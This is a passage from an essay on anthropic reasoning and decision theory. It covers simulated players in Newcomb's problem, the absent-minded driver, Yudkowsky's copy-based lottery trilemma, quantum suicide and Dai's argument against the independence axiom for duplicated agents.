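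Dai raised a different objection in the comments. An agent that expects its later selves to choose badly by its present standards has a reason to rewrite itself so that they stop updating. Most agents in the universe may descend from agents that did this, and Dai found it odd that a correct way of forming beliefs would be so rare. The essay's author replied that his own predecessors had not stopped him from updating, so what suits the descendants of agents that rewrote themselves need not suit him. He agreed that an agent in Dai's position should rewrite itself, but said it should keep the beliefs it had already formed by updating.

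## Simulated players, the absent-minded driver and causal decision theory

Briggs's result gives the thirder's credence a practical use, because an agent who follows CDT needs it to bet as she would have planned. A similar credence can change a causal theorist's answer to Newcomb's problem. He normally takes both boxes, because his choice can't affect what the predictor has already done. But if the predictor works by simulating him, he can't be sure he isn't the simulation.

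Radford Neal examines this case in *When to take one box, when to take two*. The predictor scans the player, simulates his deliberation on a fast computer, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the simulated player takes that box alone. The transparent box still holds $1,000. Neal assumes that a detailed enough simulation would be conscious, so a player who is deliberating can't tell whether he is real or simulated. (He doubts that anyone could simulate a human perfectly, but a predictor could easily copy the state of an AI and run the copy on a faster machine.)

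Suppose the player wants the real player to get as much money as possible, whichever of the two he is himself. Let q be his credence in being the simulation. If he is the simulation, taking one box gains the real player $1,000,000. If he is real, it costs him the $1,000 in the transparent box. For a causal theorist, the advantage of taking one box is therefore

q × $1,000,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000,

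which is positive if q is above 1/1001. With a credence of one half, the advantage is $499,500 and he takes one box. With a credence of 1/2000, it is −$499.50 and he takes both. His goal, his beliefs about the world and his decision rule are the same, so the measure passes the test of idleness.

An agent who chooses a policy takes one box without using q. If the simulation is perfect, the real player gets $1,000,000 if the policy is to take one box and $1,000 if it is to take both. The difference of $999,000 is twice the causal theorist's $499,500. Neal explains that it is twice as large because two players make the choice and the causal theorist counts the effect of only one.

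The threshold of 1/1001 depends on how many boxes the simulation's choice controls. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation and uses the result to fill the boxes of 9,999 identical real players, who all want to maximize their combined winnings. If each player thinks they are equally likely to be any of the 10,000 copies, they give only a 1 in 10,000 chance to being the simulation. But the simulation's choice controls 9,999 boxes, so a causal decision theorist calculates that taking one box has an expected value about $998,900 higher than taking both.

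The credence can also determine the player's choice in less extreme cases. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor with 75 per cent accuracy as one who tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the opaque box at random, and if it lands tails, he simulates the player and predicts whatever the simulation chooses. This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one player after heads and two after tails. A halfer assigns probability ¼ to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns ⅓. With $1,000 in the transparent box, both take one box. With $400,000 in it, the halfer calculates the expected gain from taking one box rather than both as ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $400,000 = −$50,000, and so takes both. The thirder calculates it as about +$66,667 and takes one. The thirder's choice matches the better policy, since always taking one box yields $750,000 on average and always taking both yields $650,000.

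A predictor could reach the same accuracy by studying statistics about people like the player, without simulating anybody. Neal thinks that the player should then take both boxes, because nothing he does now can affect the prediction. So for Neal, the right choice can differ between two predictors with the same record. To avoid this, Cooper and colleagues mention that perhaps an agent should treat anything it believes will act exactly as it does as a copy of itself, even if it is only a prediction in the predictor's mind. In many more cases, q would then be above zero, but a causal theorist who thinks of q as his chance of being a conscious simulation has no reason to accept this proposal.

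### A simulation that cares only about itself

Neal also considers a simulated player who doesn't care about the real one. The predictor will switch the simulation off whatever the simulated player chooses, so the choice doesn't affect what happens to him. For a causal theorist, taking both boxes is then worth (1 − q) × $1,000 more than taking one. This is positive for every q below 1, so he takes both, and the exact value of q no longer matters. An evidential theorist still takes one box.

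Neal doubts that this kind of selfishness is coherent. He argues that who "I" am changes from minute to minute, so someone who cares only about the present "me" should not care about his own future either. But an egoist can distinguish his successors from his duplicates. The real player and the simulation both continue from the man the predictor scanned, and neither will become the other. Dr. Evil had the same relation to Dup, and his indifference to Dup was unattractive but not obviously incoherent. Neal is more convincing when he says that a simulated player would probably feel some sympathy for someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to his own, especially when he might be that person.

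A selfish agent's choice can affect how likely she is to be a copy. In *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, pressing a button earns the original $10 instead of $9 but creates 1,000 copies. Each copy faces the same choice and receives $2 for pressing or $1 for not pressing. Pressing earns the agent a dollar more whether she is the original or a copy, so a causal decision theorist presses. But if she presses, she is almost certainly a copy with $2, and if she doesn't, she must be the original with $9.

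### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) is the source of the best-known problem in which an agent's location depends on his own choices. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. If he leaves the highway at the first junction, he ends up in a dangerous area, which is worth 0. The second junction leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The junctions look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. There is only one driver, but he makes the same decision at two points that he can't tell apart, as two copies might.

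If he can't randomise, his best plan is always to continue, which gets him to the motel. If he can, he should choose a probability p of continuing at each junction. He reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is largest when p is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

Suppose he follows this plan and finds himself at a junction. He reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two thirds of them, so over many trips, three fifths of his visits to a junction are to the first. If his credence that he is at the first junction is 3/5, exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing at the first junction is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, because he will exit at the second with probability 1/3. Continuing at the second is worth 1. Overall, continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, the same as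 exiting, so a causal theorist has no reason to depart from the plan, though he would with any other credence.

| Credence in being at the first junction | Value of exiting | Value of continuing | Preferred act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.00 | 1.50 | Exit |
| 3/5 | 1.60 | 1.60 | Neither |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.67 | Continue |

The credence of 1/2 treats the two junctions as equally likely, although the driver reaches the first more often. The credence of 2/3 comes from another rule that Piccione and Rubinstein also consider reasonable, which divides the probability of each possible trip equally among the junctions on that trip, much as a halfer does with Beauty's wakings. A causal theorist who used this rule would stick only with a plan of continuing about 74 per cent of the time, which is worth 1.316 instead of 1.333.

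Piccione and Rubinstein called the problem a paradox because the driver can also reason differently at the junction, assuming that the probability he chooses now will apply at the next junction too. If his credence that he is at the first junction is 3/5, he then wants to continue with probability 1/3, although he has learned nothing and his preferences haven't changed. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. The mistake is to count the second junction twice, once in the credence and again in the consequences. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) finds the same double counting in a version of Sleeping Beauty, where it leads a thirder who follows EDT to choose a policy worth 2 over one worth 2.5.

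Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox. In their view, the driver can control only what he does at the junction where he is, and must take his behaviour at the other one as fixed. The calculation with a credence of 3/5 makes this assumption.

### Why the credence of 3/5 works

The agreement is not a coincidence. If the driver raises p slightly, the value of his plan changes at the rate of 4 − 6p. Now compare the two acts at a junction for a driver who follows a plan with any p. Continuing is better than exiting by 4 − 3p at the first junction and worse by 3 at the second. He visits the first junction once per trip and the second p times on average, so his credences are 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p). The advantage of continuing is therefore

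[(4 − 3p) − 3p] / (1 + p) = (4 − 6p) / (1 + p).

The numerator is the rate at which the plan improves as p rises. A causal theorist with these credences wants to continue more often exactly when doing so would improve the plan, and he is indifferent at the best plan.

The same reasoning applies to other problems. A small change in a policy affects every decision that the policy governs. If the change is very small, these effects add up, so we can multiply the average number of visits to each decision point by the effect of changing the act there once, and add the results. CDT computes the same sum, divided by the average total number of visits, if its credence in being at each decision point is proportional to the average number of visits there, as it is under SIA.

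Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every optimal policy is stable in this sense, so an agent who expects to follow it at every other decision point has no reason to depart from it at this one. As Cooper and colleagues report, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2022 that a causal theorist with such credences can accept exactly those policies that no small shift towards any act would improve, to a first approximation. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves a related result for an agent with no memory that can respond only to what it currently observes. UDT is Dai's updateless decision theory, so a UDT policy is an optimal one.

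These results require the other decision-makers to be exact copies of the agent, or the agent itself at other times. Any random choices must be independent, and the expected number of decisions must be finite. The agent must also be able to randomise. Suppose the driver can't. If he plans always to continue, his credence in being at each junction is 1/2, so exiting looks worth 2 and continuing looks worth 1. If he plans always to exit, he is certain that he is at the first junction, and he would gain 4 by continuing once and exiting at the next. Neither plan is stable, although always continuing is better than always exiting.

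In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein propose a test that the best plan seems to fail. At each junction, the driver may replace his plan with a program that makes all his remaining choices. A program that continues with probability 1/3 has an expected payoff of 1 from the first junction and 3 from the second. If the driver thinks he has never switched to it before, switching seems to have an expected payoff of 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 3 = 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping his plan. But a driver who switched at every opportunity would average only 1.

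This doesn't refute the general result, because the driver's old plan was stable only when he had no program to switch to. Adding that option changes which plan is best. If he switches with probability 1/4 at each junction and otherwise follows his old plan, he averages 1.375 instead of 1.333.

Cooper and colleagues extend the agreement to environments that contain no copies of the agent but still depend on its policy. Their main condition is that the dependence be differentiable, meaning that it has a definite rate of change at every policy. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora must decide on two occasions, and a drug prevents her from remembering the first. Each time, she behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea can treat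 herself as equally likely to be any of seven decision-makers, six simulations and the real Dorothea, even if Theodora ran no simulations. Her credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation then looks more like a way of calculating how Theodora will respond to her policy than a belief about where she is.

### Stable policies can be bad

The best policy is always stable under these conditions, but a stable policy may be far from the best. Neal imagines a predictor who runs three simulations and goes by what the majority of them do. Suppose that the real player and all the simulations take one box with probability p. With equal credences, each has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, and a simulation's choice matters only if the other two disagree. The advantage of taking one box, for a causal theorist who cares about the real player's money, is

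¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000.

| Probability of taking one box | Average payoff | Stable under CDT? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000.00 | Yes |
| About 0.00017 | $999.92 | Yes |
| About 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 | Yes |
| 1 | $1,000,000.00 | No |

Neal finds that the best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more than always taking one box. But if everyone always takes both boxes, no single simulation can change the majority, so each player has a reason to take both, and they forgo almost a million dollars. The worst policy is also stable, because under it the two acts have the same causal value. Dorothea's stable policies likewise include testifying for certain, staying silent about 88 per cent of the time (the best policy) and staying silent about 36 per cent of the time (the worst).

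*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains these results by showing that the stable policies are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points for maximising expected utility. At these points, no small permitted change brings a first-order improvement. They include the global maximum, but they can also include other local maxima and local minima. The paper also proves that finding the best stable policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

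*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that a stable policy always exists in the games it studies, even with several players. But it warns that the causal calculation is only a first-order approximation, which can be badly wrong for large changes in policy. For example, a driver following the best plan values exiting and continuing equally at a junction, so every mixture of the two looks equally good to him. But he would average 0 if he always exited and 1 if he always continued. His credence therefore gives him no reason to abandon the plan, or to prefer its 2/3 probability of continuing to any other.

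### Does the driver need to know where he is?

An agent who chooses one act at a time needs the credence. Exiting leaves the driver worse off if this is the first junction and takes him home if it is the second, and CDT needs weights to combine those results. An agent who chooses a policy only has to maximise 4p − 3p², which does not include the probability of being at either junction.

Defenders of updateless decision theory conclude that the driver doesn't need a credence about which junction he is at to decide what to do. Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* models the trip as a short program that calls the driver's decision procedure at each junction with a fresh random input. The procedure calculates that it should return "exit" for a third of the possible inputs. Dai asks why Aumann and colleagues did not simply tell the driver to remember this plan, or to recalculate it at each junction.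 Their method is more complicated, can yield several plans when only one is best, and yields none if the driver can't randomise. Dai suspects that they avoided the simpler solution partly because the probability of being at the first junction "intuitively ought to play a role".

A commenter on Dai's post argues that the driver's credence in being at the first junction can't guide his decision, because it depends on what he decides. The credence is 3/5 only if he continues two thirds of the time. He therefore has to choose his plan before he can calculate the credence, and by then he no longer needs it.

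The credence also cancels out for an evidential theorist who reasons like a halfer, because she divides the probability of each history among her positions in it and then adds the parts together again. In the comments on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld shows that the best policy is acceptable to such an agent too, at least if she considers only the choices she makes on the same observation. Another commenter asked whether dividing the probability and adding it up again had any significance. Oesterheld replied that these steps make the theory a version of EDT, which traditionally comes with self-locating beliefs, but that he thought they were mathematically "nonsense".

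A causal theorist can answer that the driver doesn't need to know the best plan in advance. Suppose he starts with a plan of continuing half the time. His credence in being at the first junction is then 2/3, continuing is worth 2 and exiting is worth 4/3, so he should continue more often. If he keeps adjusting his plan in small steps, he will end up continuing with probability 2/3. Taylor hoped that her local condition would lead to fast methods in some cases, since searching for the best policy directly can be slow. The credence is therefore useful for calculation, but a policy chooser could make the same adjustments without it, by following the slope of 4p − 3p². Small adjustments can also lead to the wrong policy, as they would in Newcomb's problem with three simulations for a player who started too close to taking both boxes.

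The causal theorist's more basic answer is that the driver's choice at one junction doesn't control what he does at the other. Aumann and colleagues argue that he can coordinate his actions at the two junctions only while planning the trip. Once he reaches a junction, someone who ranks whole policies credits his present choice with effects it doesn't have. Piccione and Rubinstein reply by asking what "mysterious psychic process" could convince him that he will change his mind only once, when he will face identical circumstances later. The question is a fair one for copies that run the same code, because if one exits, so will the other. But a causal theorist can accept that the other copy will do the same and still deny that his own act causes this.

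A causal theorist can also question the standard used to rank policies. Cooper and colleagues note that they measure a policy's advance value evidentially, treating the agent's policy as evidence about everything that depends on it. If a predictor relied on a DNA sample taken at birth, a causal theorist planning at any later time would still decide to take both boxes. His credence in being a simulation separates predictors he might influence from those he can't, a distinction that policy choice ignores. The theorems don't settle whether he is right to care about this distinction. They show that, under certain conditions, some set of credences would make the best policy acceptable to him, but not that he ought to hold those credences. One could equally say that a causal theorist doesn't need policy choice if his credences already lead him to the same act.

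But policy choice has an advantage where several policies are stable, since it always picks the best of them. It can also price a bet about the driver's location. Suppose that at each junction somebody offers him a ticket that pays $1 if he is at the second. With a credence of 2/5 in being there, he should pay up to 40 cents. A policy chooser reaches the same price by noting that he will buy 5/3 tickets per trip on average and collect 2/3 of a dollar. Dai's theory makes the right decisions, but he concedes that it is unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe, because it never computes the probability of being at the first junction.

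## Winning a lottery by copying oneself

An agent that ranks policies can act well without asking what it will see next. Most people do ask, and if the answer depends on how many copies of them will see each thing, they could change it by making more copies of themselves. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) turned this idea into a method for winning the lottery.

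A conscious program buys a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, and its computer suspends it just before the draw. If the ticket loses, the computer wakes the program. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the program, wakes them for ten seconds to enjoy the news, and suspends them again. It then merges them into one program, which continues running. To merge two copies, the computer compares them bit by bit, keeps the result if every bit matches, and deletes the whole program if any bit differs.

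Five seconds after the waking, winning has a weight of 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000, and losing has a weight of almost exactly 1. By the rule that Jones and Müller derived for Freya, the program should have expected to see a win, with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor. Ten seconds later, each outcome contains one program again, and the odds return to a billion to one against. The lottery pays out as often as before, so nobody else would notice anything unusual.

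Yudkowsky called the problem a trilemma but listed five responses to it. One is to accept that the scheme works, so that a person can permanently steer her experience towards the outcome she wants by briefly using extra computing power. He compared this to having psychic powers that nobody else can detect, and was reluctant to believe in such powers.

Nick Bostrom suggested to him that the program should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. This seems to break the ordinary rule for combining probabilities. Someone who has won at five seconds will almost certainly still have won at fifteen, so the rule gives

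P(win at 15) ≈ 1 × 0.999 + 0 × 0.001 = 0.999,

whereas counting copies gives one in a billion.

A more radical response denies that any later person is "you" in any sense that matters for anticipation. On this view, you have no more reason to expect to be yourself in five seconds than to expect to be Britney Spears. Yudkowsky resisted this because it would make selfishness incoherent. He didn't believe that a truly selfish person could jump off a cliff, confident that somebody else would hit the ground.

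One could also deny that a trillion identical copies have more weight than one. But in a large enough universe every possible experience occurs somewhere, including the experiences of Boltzmann brains, and it is hard to dismiss the freakish ones without counting how often each occurs. The scheme might work even if identical copies add no weight, because each copy could look at a slightly different scene and forget the difference before the merging. There would then briefly be a trillion distinct experiences of winning.

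Finally, Yudkowsky observed that quantum branches don't allow the trick, because splitting a branch into a trillion parts and recombining them leaves its total weight unchanged. He could not see what similar law would govern computers, whose operators can add and remove processors as they like.

### Which future is yours?

Katja Grace (2011), in *On the Anthropic Trilemma*, argues that Bostrom's answer breaks no rule of probability. In her smaller version, the chance of winning is one half. The sleeper wakes once as a single person, win or lose, and goes back to sleep. She then wakes as four people if she won and as one if she lost. Four of the five possible people at the second waking are winners, so counting copies gives winning a probability of 4/5. The combining rule gives the same answer, 1 × 4/5 + 0 × 1/5 = 4/5, because the probability to use in it is that of a person at the second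 waking having a win in her past, which is also 4/5 by the same count. The rule seems to give 1/2 if the probability at the first waking is used instead.

Grace gives two other consistent answers. On the first, a single thread of experience runs from the sleeper to only one later person. The sleeper should then expect to win with probability 1/2, but a person at the second waking who doesn't know whether she is on the thread should be 80 per cent confident that she has won. On the second, all the copies are equally the sleeper's future, so she has a 1/2 chance of becoming four winners.

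One motive for the lottery scheme is that, to avoid concluding that we are Boltzmann brains, we may need to think that we are probably where observers like us are common. Grace points out that it doesn't follow that we will end up wherever our copies will be common. A random person is more likely to come from a large family than from a small one, but she can't infer from this that she will have many children.

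### What the scheme buys

Suppose the ticket costs $1 and pays $500 million. It is worth 50 cents on average, so an agent who cares about its bank balance after the merging should not buy it. Copying doesn't help, because the merged winner has the same $500 million that a single winner would have, minus the cost of running a trillion programs. If the copies shared the prize instead, each would get a twentieth of a cent.

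Now suppose the agent already has a ticket and cares only about the ten seconds of delight, which are worth $100 to anyone who experiences them. The table shows their value with and without copying.

| What the agent values | One winner | A trillion winners |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of all the delight | $0.0000001 | $100,000 |
| The average delight in each outcome | $0.0000001 | $0.0000001 |
| "My" delight, counting copies | $0.0000001 | $99.90 |
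| "My" delight, following a single thread | $0.0000001 | $0.0000001 |

An agent who values the sum gets what it wants from the copying without needing to anticipate anything. It doesn't need the lottery either, because waking a thousand copies for certain and making each of them equally happy for ten seconds would give the same expected sum of $100,000. A commenter on Grace's post asks why such an agent would bother with a ticket when it could run copies that feel the most intense euphoria possible.

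The measure changes a decision only in the last two rows. The agents in those rows both want to experience a win themselves, and they agree on every fact about the computers. If the operator charges $50 for the copying, the agent who counts copies pays and the one who follows a thread refuses.

It is hard to say what the first agent is paying for. In almost every outcome, there is one loser who has spent $50. In the remaining outcome, there are a trillion winners. If the agent counts them all as beneficiaries, it adds up their gains and should be willing to pay up to $100,000. If it cares only about the one who continues its own thread, Grace's calculation gives that thread a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a win. To justify a price near $100, the thread would have to be more likely to enter an outcome because the operator will make copies there later. Such a goal isn't contradictory,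 but it makes sense only if there is a fact about where the thread goes, and the description of the scheme doesn't establish one.

Yudkowsky felt there must be some such fact. In the discussion below his post, he said that if he resolved to care only about future selves who win, he would still expect to wake up, look at the losing numbers and wonder what had gone wrong. A commenter replied that a person's present self cares about whichever future body has a certain causal connection to it, and that natural selection has probably fixed which connection counts. A resolution can't alter that, and the person's experience would be the same if nothing more were involved. This explains, without assuming a thread, why Yudkowsky's resolution would fail. But it doesn't determine how he should weigh the winners, because all trillion have the same causal connection to the program that bought the ticket.

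In a more unpleasant version, Dai asked whether, if you were going to be tortured in an hour, you should spend the hour making copies of yourself who will escape. If you make 99, counting copies reduces the probability you assign to being tortured to one in a hundred, much as extra duplicates raised Dr. Evil's, but somebody still suffers the same torture. Dai still thought such probabilities should play no part in decisions, but he conceded that people express many of their preferences as hopes and fears about what they will experience, and that there is no obvious way to translate these into preferences about the world.

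### Trading chocolate during the draw

Armstrong found that following his own intuitions in this scheme made him exploitable. In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011), his ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and he again makes a trillion copies if it wins. Before the copying, he cares about the average welfare of his future copies, since a hundred copies having the same nice experience seem to him no better than one. Once he is a copy, he cares about himself and uses SIA to judge where he is.

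After the draw, but before anyone knows the result, somebody offers every copy two chocolate bars if the ticket has won, in return for one bar now. Beforehand, Armstrong wants his copies to refuse, because each has a one-in-a-million chance of gaining a bar and otherwise loses one, so on average they would each lose almost a whole bar. But a copy who uses SIA puts the odds of a win at a million to one in favour, and so expects to gain almost one bar from the same deal.

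He would therefore pay half a bar in advance to block the deal, and each copy would pay another half to unblock it. After a win, each copy breaks even, because it has paid half a bar twice and gained one in the trade. After a loss, he is two bars down. Like Dr. Evil, who bought a lock and then paid to open it, he would have done better to ignore both offers.

A commenter compares this to amnesia. Someone who knows he is about to forget an important fact may sensibly pay to stop his later self from acting without it, and the loss is limited. Armstrong took the problem more seriously, because anyone could repeatedly exploit an AI with these preferences. The comparison also doesn't quite fit, since the copies disagree with their earlier self because they have stopped averaging, not because they have forgotten the ticket's chance of winning. An agent that averages throughout refuses the trade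 at both times, and one that adds up everybody's chocolate accepts it at both times.

### Counting the copies

The number of copies has been clear so far, but an agent who anticipates by counting copies also needs to know how to count them. Suppose that, by law, a person's property belongs to the original and not to any copy. You have $1.2 million, and a company will copy you twice, one copy after the other, telling each copy that it is a copy before making the next. After the first copying, you have a 1/2 chance of finding yourself the original. If you are, you have another 1/2 chance after the second, so your overall chance of ending up as the original is 1/4. But at the end there are three people, and only one is the original, which suggests that the chance is 1/3.

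With 99 copies, the first method gives a chance of 1/2⁹⁹, or less than one in 10²⁹, and the second gives one in a hundred. If a machine made all the copies at once, the chance would also be one in a hundred. With two copies, someone who used the first method would pay up to $300,000 of his $1.2 million estate for that machine, since a one-third chance of owning the remaining $900,000 is worth the same as a one-quarter chance of owning the full $1.2 million. With 99 copies, he would pay nearly everything. Yet the same people would exist afterwards, with the same memories of being copied, apart from a delay that could be as short as a few milliseconds.

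A reply under *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma* says that the mistake is multiplying the halves together. That is right for somebody who follows Elga's principle of indifference and wakes at the end wondering which of the three he is. It is less clearly right for somebody who believes in a single thread, because the thread might really branch twice, with an even chance each time. He would then have to say whether copying that takes three milliseconds counts as one branching or 99. An agent who ranks only the final arrangements of people and property has no reason to pay for the faster machine.

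Merging raises similar questions. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that merging a trillion people into one destroys all but one of them, so the copies have little reason to celebrate. Another replied that a computer with needlessly thick wires could lose half its atoms without harming the person running on it, and that merging two synchronised copies is no different. The commenters disagree about whether two sets of hardware that run the same computation contain two people.

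Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, examines this question with a thought experiment in which a computer running a conscious program is split lengthwise. He first imagines a plane along the middle of every wire and component, with no current crossing it. He then slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane. Finally, he pulls the two halves apart and adjusts the power so that each carries the original current. There are now two computers running the same program. Imagining a plane can't have created a second mind, and moving two independent machines apart shouldn't have done so either, so Bostrom concludes that the second mind appeared with the insulation. Before the insulation was added, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed through the lower half instead. Afterwards, each half could have computed something different if it had received different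 inputs.

On this account, splitting the wires into two independent circuits makes two copies of the person, but doubling their thickness doesn't. A lottery player who counted copies could therefore double the weight of a win by splitting the wires with insulation after the draw, without changing anything the program computes.

The count need not be a whole number. If an engineer insulates only part of the computer, that part may support a second copy of only a fragment of the experience. If she builds the computer from parts that respond correctly only with a certain probability, it may still go through all the right steps by luck. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience would vanish at some precise level of unreliability, and suggests that such a machine might support, say, 0.85 of a mind. There would be less of the experience, in the sense that there is less pain when one person is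 in pain than when two are, but it would not feel fainter to the program.

Bostrom has two main reasons for thinking that copying a brain duplicates its experience. First, if it didn't, there would be nothing wrong with copying a brain in severe pain. And if the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already, so nobody could cause any new pain. Second, in an infinite universe, some observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin even if it is really 2.7. Our reading of 2.7 is evidence only because correct readings are much more common than mistaken ones, and they are more common only if we count identical experiences separately.

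The argument from pain assumes that more of the same pain is worse. Someone who accepts this can use Bostrom's count to work out how many victims or beneficiaries there are and add up what happens to them. The argument from temperature supports a rule about what an observer should believe now. Grace's distinction implies that neither argument shows that the lottery player should expect to end up where the insulation is.

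### Deleting the losers

Yudkowsky's scheme raises the proportion of winners by adding winners, but removing losers would also raise it. In the many-worlds version, known as quantum suicide, a quantum measurement triggers a device that kills the experimenter instantly on half the branches by weight and leaves him unharmed on the rest. The physicist Max Tegmark, who publicised the idea, argued that the experimenter should be certain of finding himself alive, because nobody is left on the other branches to find anything. By this reasoning, a lottery player who arranged to die on every losing branch could be certain of winning.

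Jacques Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, replies that this confuses a ratio with an amount. He uses "measure" for the amount of consciousness, which he takes to be proportional to a branch's Born weight. The "effective probability" of an outcome is the measure of people who see it, divided by the total measure of people who see anything. Measure and effective probability can be treated as interchangeable in everyday situations, where the total stays the same, but not when people die, because the total then falls.

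In this example, an ordinary life has a value of 1, a lottery winner's life has a value of 3, and the total measure before the draw is 1.

| | Everyone survives | Only winners survive |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of winners | 0.000000001 | 0.000000001 |
| Total measure | 1 | 0.000000001 |
| Effective probability of having won | 0.000000001 | 1 |
| Measure × value, added up | 1.000000002 | 0.000000003 |
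| Average value for survivors | 1.000000002 | 3 |

The deaths create no winners and raise the effective probability only by removing nearly everyone else from the total. Mallah proposes that people should maximise, and usually want to maximise, the sum of measure times quality of life. By that standard, the plan destroys almost everything of value to the player. With the fifty-fifty device, he says, the loss is for practical purposes equivalent to a 50 per cent chance of death.

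To illustrate this, he supposes that the device wounds its victims, who take several minutes to die. During those minutes, some copies are unharmed and others are dying, and the experiment was obviously a bad idea. When the wounded copies die, their consciousness doesn't pass into the survivors, so the survivors are no better off than before. If the deaths had been instantaneous, the survivors would be in exactly the same physical state, so the result would be no better.

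Papineau argued similarly that if an outcome is valuable because it contains my future experiences, an outcome without them must be worth less. Tappenden replied that when death is possible, a person's expectations may no longer match the weights of the branches. Mallah answers that expectations aren't at issue, because the experimenter knows exactly what will happen on every branch. For the surviving branches to make up the loss, they would have to gain consciousness when people on other branches died, although nothing physical passes between them.

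Mallah also argues that our ages are evidence against immortality. If people lived forever, nearly all their experience would come after a normal lifespan, so we should be very surprised to find ourselves within one. This argument assumes that one's present age is a random draw from one's whole life, which Adlam's argument puts in doubt. Mallah's reply about lost measure doesn't depend on that assumption.

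Whether quantum suicide is a mistake depends on what people want, as Mallah admits. He says that no utility function is correct or incorrect, but that in his many discussions with defenders of quantum suicide, they turned out to want more measure and didn't realise they would lose it. His paper *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* says that reducing measure has the same effect as reducing the number of people. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to go on living, but it doesn't refute an agent who cares only about the average value of life among survivors. A commenter on Armstrong's chocolate post argued against averaging over copies on the grounds that it recommends this kind of suicide. Armstrong answered that he averages within each possible universe, so whether he would favour the plan depends on the value he gives to a universe that contains none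 of his copies. In an ordinary lottery with only one result, giving such a universe a value of zero is enough to make the plan terrible.

People who accept many worlds disagree about whether one should always expect to survive. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025) lists Tegmark among those who think so, and Sean Carroll, Papineau and Wallace among those who think many worlds makes no difference to the danger of dying.

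### Three buttons and the independence axiom

All these calculations multiply the value of what happens to a copy by a weight and add up the results. In 2009 Dai argued that this can be a mistake even when the weights are right. His target was the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility. It states that for any outcomes A, B and C and any probability p above zero, you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer

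pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C,

where each expression is a gamble that gives the first outcome with probability p and C otherwise. If only one of the outcomes will happen, this is plausible. What you would have got in the other case should not affect how much you like what you get. But if p is the probability of being a particular copy, both outcomes happen, to different copies, and one may affect the value of the other.

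In Dai's example, somebody copies you while you sleep, and you and the clone wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. You want at least one of you to receive an effective vaccine. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and each has a 50% chance of being effective. You and the clone reason identically, so you both press the same button.

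| Button | Original gets | Clone gets | Chance that at least one is immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vaccine A | Vaccine A | 1/2 |
| B | Vaccine B | Vaccine B | 1/2 |
| C | Vaccine A | Vaccine B | 1 |

C is obviously the best button to press. But if you treat "I am the original" as an event with probability 1/2, C is a gamble with even chances of vaccine A and vaccine B. You are indifferent between A and B, so the independence axiom implies that you should also be indifferent between either of them and C. Yet you strongly prefer C. If a coin toss had chosen one vaccine for both of you, indifference would have been correct, because the chance of success would again have been 1/2.

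Armstrong makes the same point with a messenger in *Duplication versus probability* (2018). A soldier carrying an urgent message falls into a deep hole. He can pull a lever that creates a duplicate of him outside, or break the lever open and use its wiring as a rope, with a 50 per cent chance of climbing out. If he cares only about the message, he should pull the lever, because the duplicate is certain to deliver it. Anyone who treated the duplication as a 50 per cent chance of being outside would see no difference between the two plans. Armstrong allows that some selfish agents would be indifferent. A commenter objected that nobody had claimed duplication was exactly like probability, only that repeated copying gives most of the copies records that look random. That is true, but the soldier can't choose between the plans on the basis of how the copies' records would look.

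The best reply in defense of expected utility is that Dai describes the outcomes too narrowly. Pressing button C leads to "one of us gets each vaccine", whichever copy you are, rather than to "I get vaccine A" or "I get vaccine B". The only uncertainty is then about which vaccine works, which is an ordinary fact about the world. Pressing C has an expected utility of 1 and pressing either A or B has an expected utility of 1/2, which doesn't conflict with the axiom. Likewise, pulling the lever leads to a delivered message.

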